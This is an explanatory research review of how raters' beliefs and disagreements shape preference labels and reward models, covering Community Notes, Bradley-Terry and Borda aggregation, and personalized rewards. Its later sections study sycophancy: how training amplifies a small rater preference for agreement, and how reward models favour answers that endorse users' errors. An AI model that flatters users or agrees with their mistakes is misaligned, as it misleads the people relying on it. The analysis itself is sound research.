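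Partisanship was more obvious when people could choose what to check. Martel and colleagues cite a study of Birdwatch, the volunteer fact-checking programme that Twitter began in 2021 (now Community Notes). In that study, Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that users were more likely to flag posts from the other political side and to rate fact-checks highly when someone on their own side had written them. The second finding is closer to preference labelling, because these users were judging the quality of someone else's text.

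Martel and colleagues then asked professional fact-checkers to assess 461 tweets that users had flagged in the programme's first months. About 83% of the flags were on tweets that favoured the other party. The fact-checkers agreed that the tweet was misleading for 81% of these flags and for 71% of the flags on tweets that favoured the user's own party, so flags against the other party were no less accurate. We can't tell how much of the imbalance in flagging was bias, because nobody knows how many misleading tweets of each kind the users had seen. A later version of the paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, reaches the same overall conclusion, that politically motivated people show more bias but equal or better judgment of what is false.

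Ruth's label could be biased in the same way, because she looks for faults mainly in answer B. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) found that small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people agreed closely with professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles chosen by the researchers. Rating AI answers is only partly like this, because the project chooses the pair of answers but the rater chooses which sentences to check.

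### Beliefs about the AI itself

Raters also have opinions about the systems they are judging. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined an objective labelling task in which people checked AI-suggested labels. Those with more negative attitudes to AI changed the suggestions more often. They changed more labels that were already right, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. These results cover less than half of the participants, because the rest hadn't taken the attitude survey. General distrust of AI should matter less when raters compare two AI answers, since it applies to both.

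Beliefs about what a system can do may have more effect. They are also easier to change in an experiment than lifelong political views. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, changed them by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally along the same route, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

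People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would favour caution more strongly about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

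This result calls for caution because the final analysis included only 46 people per group, out of 259 who took part, and only the choices they said they were extremely confident about. The videos might have affected people's confidence as well as their choices. The crashes may also have made participants more anxious about driving in general, although those who saw them did write less favourably about the car's skills.

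If beliefs about an agent's ability do affect ratings, the effect isn't necessarily a bias. A rater who has good evidence that a self-driving car drives badly should prefer a cautious route, because that is the better choice for a poor driver. Dandekar and colleagues keep the logistic form of the Bradley-Terry model but score each action by how well things would turn out if the agent then behaved as the rater expects.

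They tested the consequences in a simulated grid with cliffs, where an agent sometimes made random moves. A flawless agent earned 7.92 points on average when the simulated rater believed it was flawless, but 1.71 when the rater expected 30% of its moves to be random. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four skill levels. When 10% of moves were random, the agent did better if the rater assumed it was flawless.

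A rater might mark down a chatbot's correct calculation because she assumes the model can't do arithmetic. *Diverging Preferences* attributed only 4% of contested pairs to disagreement about what a model can do, so such assumptions probably explain little of the disagreement in ordinary preference data.

### Why approval isn't proof of misreading

The PARETO results fit both the belief-driven account and the view that raters disagree for good reasons. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether people favour taxing carbon emissions, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. A rater who approves of an answer because it defends a value they share hasn't misread anything. Raters may also be reasoning correctly when they doubt an answer because it contradicts what they have good reason to believe, as critics of the classic psychology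 experiments argued.

Raters' beliefs probably matter less in everyday rating than they did in this study. Participants rated answers about some of the most divisive issues in American politics, while most preference data includes many requests on which people have no firm position. Participants also stated their own position just before rating each answer, which may have encouraged them to rate consistently with it. They had no guidelines telling them to put accuracy first.

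PARETO also had raters score answers one at a time, whereas reward models usually learn from a choice between two answers. Someone who gives a conservative answer 0.75 and a liberal one 0.5 would probably choose the conservative one, but seeing both together could change that judgment. Raters might notice more easily that each answer is one-sided. They might also become more partisan, because choosing one answer means rejecting the other side's.

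### Reversing the conclusions

A better experiment would adapt the 1979 death-penalty design to AI answers. To separate what raters believe from what they want, researchers would ask them how likely they think it is that immigration lowers wages and, in a separate question, how much immigration they would like. They would ask these questions several weeks before the rating task, so that the questions didn't prompt raters to make their ratings consistent with their answers.

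The researchers would then write two answers to "Does immigration lower wages?", one based on a comparison of cities and the other on a survey of employers. Each answer would have two versions with invented results, identical except for the conclusion. Half the raters would see the city answer conclude that wages fell and the employer answer conclude that they didn't. The other half would see the conclusions reversed. If Ruth and people like her choose the answer that says wages fell in both groups, they are following the conclusion. If they choose the city answer in both groups, they prefer that kind of evidence. People with no view on immigration would rate the answers beforehand to check that they were about equally good.

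Each rater would judge either the accuracy of each answer, its clarity or how much they approved of it, because the ratings in PARETO correlated so strongly that asking one person for all three would be risky. Both answers would contain the same number of small mistakes, such as a percentage that doesn't match the figures beside it. The researchers would log which claims raters looked up and which mistakes they found.

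To account for reasonable doubt about unlikely conclusions, the researchers could tell a random half of the raters that an independent statistician had confirmed the main results, then tell everyone afterwards that the results were invented. The raters in that half would have much less reason to take an unexpected conclusion as a sign of carelessness. If Ruth were told this and still found the unwelcome answer badly written, or overlooked the mistakes in the welcome one, her prior belief would do little to justify her ratings.

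The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Approval | Accuracy and clarity | Checking and mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-driven reading | Follows the conclusion | Both follow the conclusion, even after confirmation | Raters check the unwelcome answer more and find more of its mistakes, even after confirmation |
| Reasonable prior belief | Follows the conclusion, but less after confirmation | Accuracy follows the conclusion until confirmation, and clarity never does | Raters check the unwelcome answer more, but only until confirmation |
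| Different values | Follows the conclusion | Neither follows the conclusion | Raters check both answers equally |
| Different tastes | Follows the kind of evidence | Clarity may follow the kind of evidence | Checking doesn't depend on the conclusion |
| Error or unsettled opinion | Follows neither and often changes on a retest | Both vary unpredictably | Raters miss mistakes in both answers about equally |

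Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the size of each effect would help to separate them. If an answer's conclusion shifted its accuracy rating by one point before the statistician's confirmation and by 0.4 points after it, reasonable doubt would account for roughly 0.6 points of the original shift. The remaining 0.4 would be the best estimate of how much raters' beliefs affected their reading, although some of it might come from raters who don't trust the statistician.

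The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. The average bias in the psychology experiments corresponds to choosing the welcome conclusion 64% of the time. If raters do the same, about 100 independent choices would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias by the usual statistical standard. If they choose it 54% of the time, the experiment would need about 1,200 choices. To find out how much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data is explained by raters' beliefs, the same people would also have to rate answers to a random sample of everyday prompts.

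## What a reward model learns when raters pull in opposite directions

Suppose half of a company's raters think like Ruth and half like Daniel. Ruth's group prefers answer A, which says that immigration lowers wages, 80% of the time, and Daniel's group prefers it 20% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on labels from Ruth's group would give A a reward ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, higher than the other answer's, and one trained only on labels from Daniel's group would give A a reward lower by the same amount. Across both groups, raters prefer A in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of cases, so a model trained on all the labels learns a gap of zero, just as it would if every rater chose at random.

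If 60% of the raters belong to Ruth's group, A wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the labels, and the gap is about 0.24. A developer might conclude that raters slightly prefer A, although nobody in the pool has a slight preference. If the company had hired 60% of its raters from Daniel's group, the gap would be −0.24.

Whether this cancelling is good depends on why the groups disagree. If A and B are equally good, and Ruth and Daniel disagree only because their beliefs affect how they read the answers, then zero is the correct gap and the opposed biases have done no harm on this pair. If the groups want different things from an answer, a gap of zero doesn't show that either answer will disappoint half of the users.

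### Following one rater instead of adding more

The company can't tell which situation it is in by adding more raters per pair. Two raters from the same group agree 68% of the time and two from different groups agree 32% of the time, so two raters picked at random agree half the time, as they would if each tossed a coin. With a thousand labels on the pair, the company would only have a more precise estimate of the same 50%.

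Following each rater across two similar pairs, each with one answer on either side of the wage question, helps distinguish opposing groups from raters who choose at random. A rater who tosses a coin takes the same side twice 50% of the time. A rater who picks their group's side 80% of the time does so 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. About 60 raters who each judged two such pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company has to record who gave each label and show raters similar or repeated pairs.

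Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* and add a third possibility, in which raters have no preference but the form makes them choose. One anonymous label per rater reveals only the average preference. A 50% rate therefore fits coin-tossing, a lasting split and a pool of people with no opinion equally well, and better statistical methods cannot separate them.

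Two changes to data collection can distinguish raters with opposing preferences from raters with none. A "no preference" option shows how many raters are indifferent. Having raters label the same comparison more than once shows how much of their disagreement persists. The measure of persistent disagreement is twice the difference between the rate at which different raters disagree and the rate at which raters disagree with themselves. It is 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36 for Ruth and Daniel's groups and zero for coin-tossers. It equals the variance of raters' leanings on a scale from −1 (always B) to +1 (always A), where the two groups sit at +0.6 and −0.6.

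The proof assumes that raters judge a pair afresh when they see it again. A rater who remembers her earlier choice and sticks to it will make the split look more durable than it is. This is a reason to use similar pairs instead of identical ones. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, and they point out that a lasting split may come from values or from something more mundane, such as different understandings of the task.

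Developers could also have people compare more than two answers at once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers cannot recover differing preferences from choices between two answers alone and need comparisons among three. OpenAI had such comparisons for InstructGPT before it split its raters' rankings into pairs.

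### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's group, the instructions the rater was following, or the kind of mistake people make when tired. The paper proves that when Bradley-Terry training combines labels from different hidden contexts, it ranks answers by their Borda count.

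The Borda count comes from voting theory, where candidates earn points for every rival that a voter ranks below them. Here it is the average rate at which an answer beats the other answers. Training raises an answer's score as long as the model predicts fewer wins for it, over all its opponents, than it actually had, and lowers the score if the model predicts too many. It settles when the two totals match. Because a higher score always means more predicted wins, the answers end up in order of their average win rates. (The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all answers, and a model that can give any answer any score.)

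Win rates measure how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose hearing about it is worth 20 points to each low-income student and −1 point to every other student, who finds it annoying. If 80% of customers have high incomes, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average. But answers that mention it win only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

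Ignoring how strongly raters feel also has an advantage, because a fanatic's label counts no more than anyone else's. But voters can manipulate a Borda count. A rater who wants answer A to win can vote against A's strongest rival even when comparing it with answers he considers worse.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that if hidden context affects every answer in the same way, like ordinary random error, ranking answers by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average value. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide raters more than others do. In that case, no method can always recover the average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

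*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this impossibility result to a wider range of assumptions about how people choose. It also shows that a ranking by win rate depends on which answers the developer included. In one example, two equal groups judge three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited labels, because one of them does better against the third.

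Shirali and colleagues used a formula to estimate how much different groups of Americans favoured each option in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. However, these preferences were estimates, and the options were survey answers rather than AI responses.

In another example, one third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but medium ones have the highest win rate. They win by only 50.3% to 49.7%, a reward gap of about 0.01, so training on these scores would push a language model very weakly towards medium summaries.

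An experiment with simulated raters suggests that the distortion can be modest. Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF data as if three equal groups had judged it, one preferring long answers, one short and one medium-length. An ordinary reward model trained on the anonymous labels ranked answers correctly by the groups' average value in 89.6% of test cases. Training only on comparisons on which all three groups agreed raised this to 93.9%. Real raters differ over more than length, so the distortion could be larger with them.

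### Decisive scores for contested pairs

If opposed labels cancel, a reward model should be close to indifferent between answers that divide raters. *Diverging Preferences* tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The researchers trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every rater's label. They then applied the models to 500 new pairs from each data set and recorded the probability that each model gave to whichever answer it scored higher. The averages were:

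| Pairs in the test | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Raters disagreed | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Most raters saw a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The reward models scored the two responses in a contested pair almost as far apart as those in a pair raters agreed on, so a small reward gap did not reliably identify disagreement. When one strongly contested pair and one other pair were picked at random, the contested pair had the smaller gap only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. An AI judge had the same weakness on MultiPref, where it named a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

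Trained models can remain decisive even when labels like Ruth's and Daniel's cancel, and majority voting is one of several reasons. In the pool with 60% from Ruth's group, a single label favours A 56% of the time. A majority vote among five raters favours A 61% of the time, and a vote among 101 would do so 89% of the time. The reward gap that fits these results grows from 0.24 to 0.45 to about 2.1, so a narrow majority comes to look nearly unanimous even though no rater has changed their mind.

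Voting can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on every label show the same pattern. Including the conflicting labels made their scores less decisive, but by about as much for pairs where raters agreed as for pairs where they didn't. On MultiPref, the average score fell from 0.79 to 0.67 for agreed pairs and from 0.80 to 0.66 for contested ones.

Suppose raters choose the longer answer 66% of the time overall. On some questions nearly all of them prefer it, and on others they split evenly. A reward model that judges new pairs by general features, and has learned to recognise length but not which questions divide raters over length, will predict a 66% preference for the longer answer on both kinds of question.

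The same thing can happen with beliefs. The preferences of Ruth's and Daniel's groups may cancel out so completely that the model gives no weight to what an answer concludes about wages. But if answer A also has headings, and most raters like headings on other topics, the model will prefer A for its headings. The gap in the example is zero only if the two answers are alike in every other way the model has learned to reward.

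The results are also less damning than they look, because contested pairs aren't always evenly divided. If three of four MultiPref raters preferred one answer and the fourth clearly preferred the other, the pair counts as contested, and a probability of about 75% would be right. In such cases, the model's mistake is that it doesn't assign a higher probability to the preferred answer in pairs on which everyone agreed. The averages must also exceed 50% because they are for whichever answer the model preferred, so the figures for ties are a better baseline than 50%.

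A reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores instead of choices did somewhat better. With scores combined across raters, the average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points in agreed pairs and 1.22 in contested ones.

### Predicting a range of scores

The Bradley-Terry model has only one way to represent disagreement, which is to move the scores closer together. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe the alternative of predicting a distribution of scores for each answer. In the most common version, the distribution is a bell curve with an average m and a spread s, and

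P(A beats B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A large spread pulls the probability towards 50% without changing either average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model's training data didn't include which instruction each rater had followed. The text of an answer accounted for 89% of the variation in the model's scores when it was trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% with the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with both. The drop signaled that the model lacked information that had affected the labels.

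They then scored each answer cautiously, using a value near the bottom of its predicted range. This penalises answers that are very good by one standard and terrible by another. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The best cautious model did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower.

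The results for ordinary disagreement are weaker. *Diverging Preferences* introduced a version that also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong. This version ranked a strongly contested pair as more divisive than another pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted how raters would distribute their scores from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2. That accuracy is better than chance, but too low for the model to replace asking several people.

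Comparisons alone also can't determine the size of the averages and spreads in a bell-curve model, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding judgments of whether an individual answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If 84% of judgments put an answer above the low bar and 16% above the high one, its average lies halfway between the bars and its spread is half the distance between them. In their experiments, however, other reward models or AI judges supplied these judgments, so the estimated spread partly reflects how those models rate quality.

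On the wage question, the scores for answer A form two clusters, one from each group, with few raters near the middle, so a bell curve would be the wrong shape for them. Even a model that can represent two clusters doesn't show which raters belong to each, or whether values or biased reading put them there. A developer can use it to identify divisive answers, but somebody then has to look at each answer and decide what to do.

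### One reward function per rater

If the company knows who gave each label, it can make the reward depend on the rater. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* by inferring a hidden variable for each user and using it as an input to the reward model.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a simpler structure. All users share a few base reward functions, and each user has a personal set of weights:

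reward for user u = w₁(u) × R₁(x, y) + w₂(u) × R₂(x, y) + …

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The method begins with a table that has a row for every user and a column for every pair of answers. A standard decomposition finds a few patterns that together reproduce most of the table, which gives a first estimate of the weights. The method then trains a language model to predict the patterns from the text, and finally adjusts the weights and the reward functions together. A new user needs only a handful of weights instead of a whole reward model.

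One base function is enough for Ruth and Daniel. It scores answer A 1.39 points above answer B. Ruth's group has a weight of +1 and Daniel's has a weight of −1, so the model now predicts that Ruth will choose A 80% of the time and Daniel 20%, whatever the size of each group.

The company can also calculate the average reward, which it couldn't do with anonymous labels. With 60% of raters in Ruth's group, A's average advantage is 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.28, close to the 0.24 from pooled labels. The two figures differ more when raters have stronger preferences. If each group chose its own side 99% of the time, the average advantage would be 0.92, but pooled labels would give 0.40. Shirali and colleagues suggest relabelling the training data with these averages, which requires training and storing several reward models. They add that how much weight each group deserves is a social and political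 question as well as a technical one.

A rater-specific model learns whatever helps predict a person's labels, whether that is a value or a bias. Suppose Ruth's gap of 1.39 has two parts. Her view that an answer about wages should put low-paid workers first contributes 0.82. Her tendency to overlook weak evidence when she likes the conclusion adds 0.57, about the size of the average political bias that Ditto and colleagues found. Her labels depend only on the total, so a model that attributed the whole gap to her values would predict her choices equally well as one that attributed it all to bias.

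Testing the model on more of Ruth's labels can't expose the mistake, because those labels have the same bias. If the company then trains an assistant to please her, the assistant will learn that she accepts evidence from one city as long as it suggests that immigration lowers wages. The assistant will be sycophantic even though the reward model predicts her ratings correctly. To separate the two parts, the company would need an experiment like the one with reversed conclusions.

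### Rewarding what both groups like

A developer who wants one assistant for everybody could look for answers that people like despite their differences. Community Notes does this with the notes that volunteers attach to misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter). Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the algorithm, which predicts each rating as

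rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the terms everyday names. The "general mood", μ, is a baseline for all ratings, "contributor friendliness", i_u, is how lenient a rater is, and "note helpfulness", i_n, is the note's quality. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, f_u, matches the note's, f_n. It is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics and works out all these numbers from the ratings, by placing people who rate notes alike close together.

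Suppose the baseline is 0.5, nobody is especially lenient, and the viewpoints of Ruth's and Daniel's groups are +1 and −1. A note that averages 0.8 from Ruth's group and 0.2 from Daniel's fits the formula with a viewpoint of 0.3 and a quality of zero. A note that averages 0.9 from both groups has a viewpoint of zero and a quality of 0.4, which just meets X's publication threshold of 0.40. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that notes generally get a large viewpoint term and a small quality term when they split people by viewpoint, and the reverse when they appeal across viewpoints.

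If 60% of raters came from Ruth's group, the partisan note's average rating would rise to 0.56, but its quality score would stay at zero. A plain average favours notes that match the larger group's views, which this formula largely avoids. Training strengthens this effect by penalising large quality and leniency terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint terms. The algorithm therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high quality score only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful.

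Wojcik and colleagues compared this approach with an earlier rule that published notes if at least 84% of ratings were "helpful". In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by the new kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the figure was 22%. But the researchers also used this survey to choose among algorithms, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. In a new survey four months later, the figure for the chosen algorithm's notes was 26%.

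The same idea could work for preference labels. A developer could separate the part of each label that reflects the rater's viewpoint from the part that reflects an advantage people recognise whatever their viewpoint, and train the reward model only on the second part. Answers A and B would then get equal scores, while the balanced answers that both sides liked in PARETO would score well. But the method needs several ratings per item and several items per rater. The original version used only notes with at least five ratings and people who had rated at least ten notes, whereas most InstructGPT pairs had a single rater.

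It also depends on how the algorithm represents viewpoints. X places everyone on a single line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that one line isn't enough. The main division was between left and right, but a second, largely independent division, which they interpret as trust in institutions, helped predict new ratings. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement along the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second line to the model didn't raise the quality scores of the most divisive notes, and some of them may simply be less helpful. But a one-line model can't show that people at one end of the second line support them.

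Raters may also change their behaviour if their standing depends on agreement. In September 2022, the programme began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched a note's eventual status, and required a good enough score to write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between viewpoint match and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

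Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as people adapting to the majority. The programme was changing in other ways at the time, so a before-and-after comparison can't prove it, although long-standing users shifted more than newcomers. A company that pays or keeps raters according to how often they match the consensus gives them the same incentive, and could end up with data in which opposed groups seem to have merged.

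The formula does not measure whether an answer is true. If an answer about vaccines is correct but one group rejects it because of a false belief, it gets a large viewpoint term and a low quality score, just as a partisan answer would. An answer that repeats an error both groups believe gets a small viewpoint term and a high quality score, because approval from both groups counts towards quality.

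## What a reward model learns when raters share the same tilt

Raters can give conflicting labels on a topic and still train a reward model to prefer answers that agree with the user. Suppose Ruth and Daniel disagree about whether immigration lowers wages, and each writes prompts and then judges the answers. Ruth asks, "How much has immigration cut wages for builders?" and prefers an answer that accepts her premise. Daniel asks, "Why do people still think immigration lowers wages?" and prefers an answer that accepts his.

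If the pool has equal numbers of raters like Ruth and Daniel, their labels still cancel out on the wage question. But if each picks the answer on their own side 80% of the time, answers that agree with the prompt win 80% of the comparisons and get a reward 1.39 higher than answers that disagree. The model can learn this pattern without information about the raters because its input includes the prompt. Opposing biases on wages therefore produce a shared tilt towards sycophancy.

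Having a stranger rate the answers to each prompt would remove the tilt in this example. Half of the strangers would share the prompt writer's view, so answers that agree with the writer would win 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of the time. This would help much less with common misconceptions. If 90% of raters hold the same false belief, and all raters still pick the answer that matches their own view 80% of the time, strangers will prefer an answer that endorses the error 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time.

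### Agreement in real preference labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of this tilt in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

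Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthful answers also had an advantage. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views would beat an otherwise similar one at most about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24.

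In this data, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers, so the user's belief and the rater's are usually the same. Sharma and colleagues therefore can't tell whether raters were rewarding agreement with their own opinions or would have liked a supportive answer whatever opinion the user expressed. Nobody recorded whether the crowdworkers believed what they wrote, so some may have expressed opinions they didn't hold.

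Agreement is often the right response, too, as when a user says that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI model grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They graded answers from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a website where people vote on anonymous models' answers) and Community Alignment (the data set from *Cultivating Pluralism*).

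| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

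Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, because it was often strongest when the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters favoured agreement even more when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. As the stakes went from low to high, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

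Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these labels don't support the simple claim that raters generally reward flattery. They add that a model trained on many valid claims might still learn the broader rule that agreement earns reward, and apply it to users who are wrong.

### How training magnifies a small tilt

A preference of 59% or 60% may sound too weak to matter, but training can turn it into a much larger change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. A mixed pair contains one of each. Only mixed pairs show directly whether raters prefer agreement to correction, so the measure of bias is an average over them:

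B = average of ln( P / (1 − P) ),

where P is the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If P is 60% for every mixed pair, B is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels exactly, B equals the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. When the fit is imperfect, a positive B still guarantees a positive gap as long as B is large enough compared with the model's errors.

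Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still receive less reward on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of the time, and the other 10% endorse something so dangerous that they win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B, their average reward advantage, is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 3.89, or about −0.02.

The next step is to train the language model against these rewards. Developers usually reward high-scoring answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, and a number β sets how much the reward counts relative to that penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If all agreeing answers score 0.405 higher than all corrections,

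new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × 0.405).

Suppose the model agrees with the user's error 30% of the time before training, and β is 5. The odds of agreement start at 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Training multiplies them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises them to 3.25. The model now agrees with the error about 76% of the time, although raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time. A developer would get the same 76% by generating four answers and keeping the one with the highest score, since the chance that at least one of the four agrees is 1 − 0.7⁴.

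Even a 56% preference for agreement, the upper limit Sharma and colleagues give for a single feature, would raise the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 59% at this value of β. Majority voting strengthens the bias. If five independent raters each prefer agreement 60% of the time, their majority prefers it 68% of the time, and training on the majority labels raises the model's rate to 95%.

Training has less effect on a model that rarely agrees with errors to begin with. If it agrees with an error only 1% of the time before training, the same calculation gives about 7% afterward.

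Shapira and colleagues also show that when training is strong, the average gap doesn't always predict whether agreement will rise. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are superb, score 2, agreement has a much higher average. With β at 1, a model that starts at 30% agreement rises to 47%. With β at 5, it falls to about 5%, because training concentrates on the few superb corrections.

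### Do reward models favour agreement with errors?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. Some prompts were factual questions with a user's opinion attached, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In others, the user challenged the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with three reward models.

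Answers that agreed with a user's mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so they probably hadn't learned a simple rule that agreement is good. Still, an assistant trained on these scores would be rewarded for repeating a user's mistake on about one question in three.

The 30–40% figure may be too high or too low. For the agreeing answers, the model was instructed to support the user and not to admit that the user could be wrong, so those answers may have sounded more confident. The researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts contained no error to correct, such as a published example in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue. An appendix lists a type of prompt in which the user's guess is right, and if those prompts counted towards the total, some of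 the agreement was justified.

Shapira and colleagues then tested the prediction about training by generating up to N answers per prompt with another model and keeping the one with the highest score. As N increased, agreement with the user rose on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the amplification theory, but it provides little evidence about human raters because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers.

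The link to human raters is weaker than the link between reward and behaviour. The researchers chose reward models trained on human comparisons rather than AI feedback, which makes AI labels an unlikely explanation. But they didn't ask people to judge the 128 answers, so nobody knows whether raters would have shown the same preferences. A small reward model might favour an error simply because it can't identify the right answer.

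Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, a feature's correlation with a reward model's choices averaged +0.36, while its correlation with people's choices averaged −0.12. Reward models especially favored vague and jargon-filled answers that people didn't like. A reward model's bias therefore doesn't prove that its raters had the same bias.

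With sycophancy, by contrast, people chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar or slightly lower rate. The models and people still disagreed on about 40% of individual pairs, compared with 50% for independent coin tosses, so the similar rates don't mean that the models had learned which flattering answers people like. AI models acting as judges showed the clearest preference for sycophancy in this study, choosing the sycophantic answer 75% to 85% of the time.

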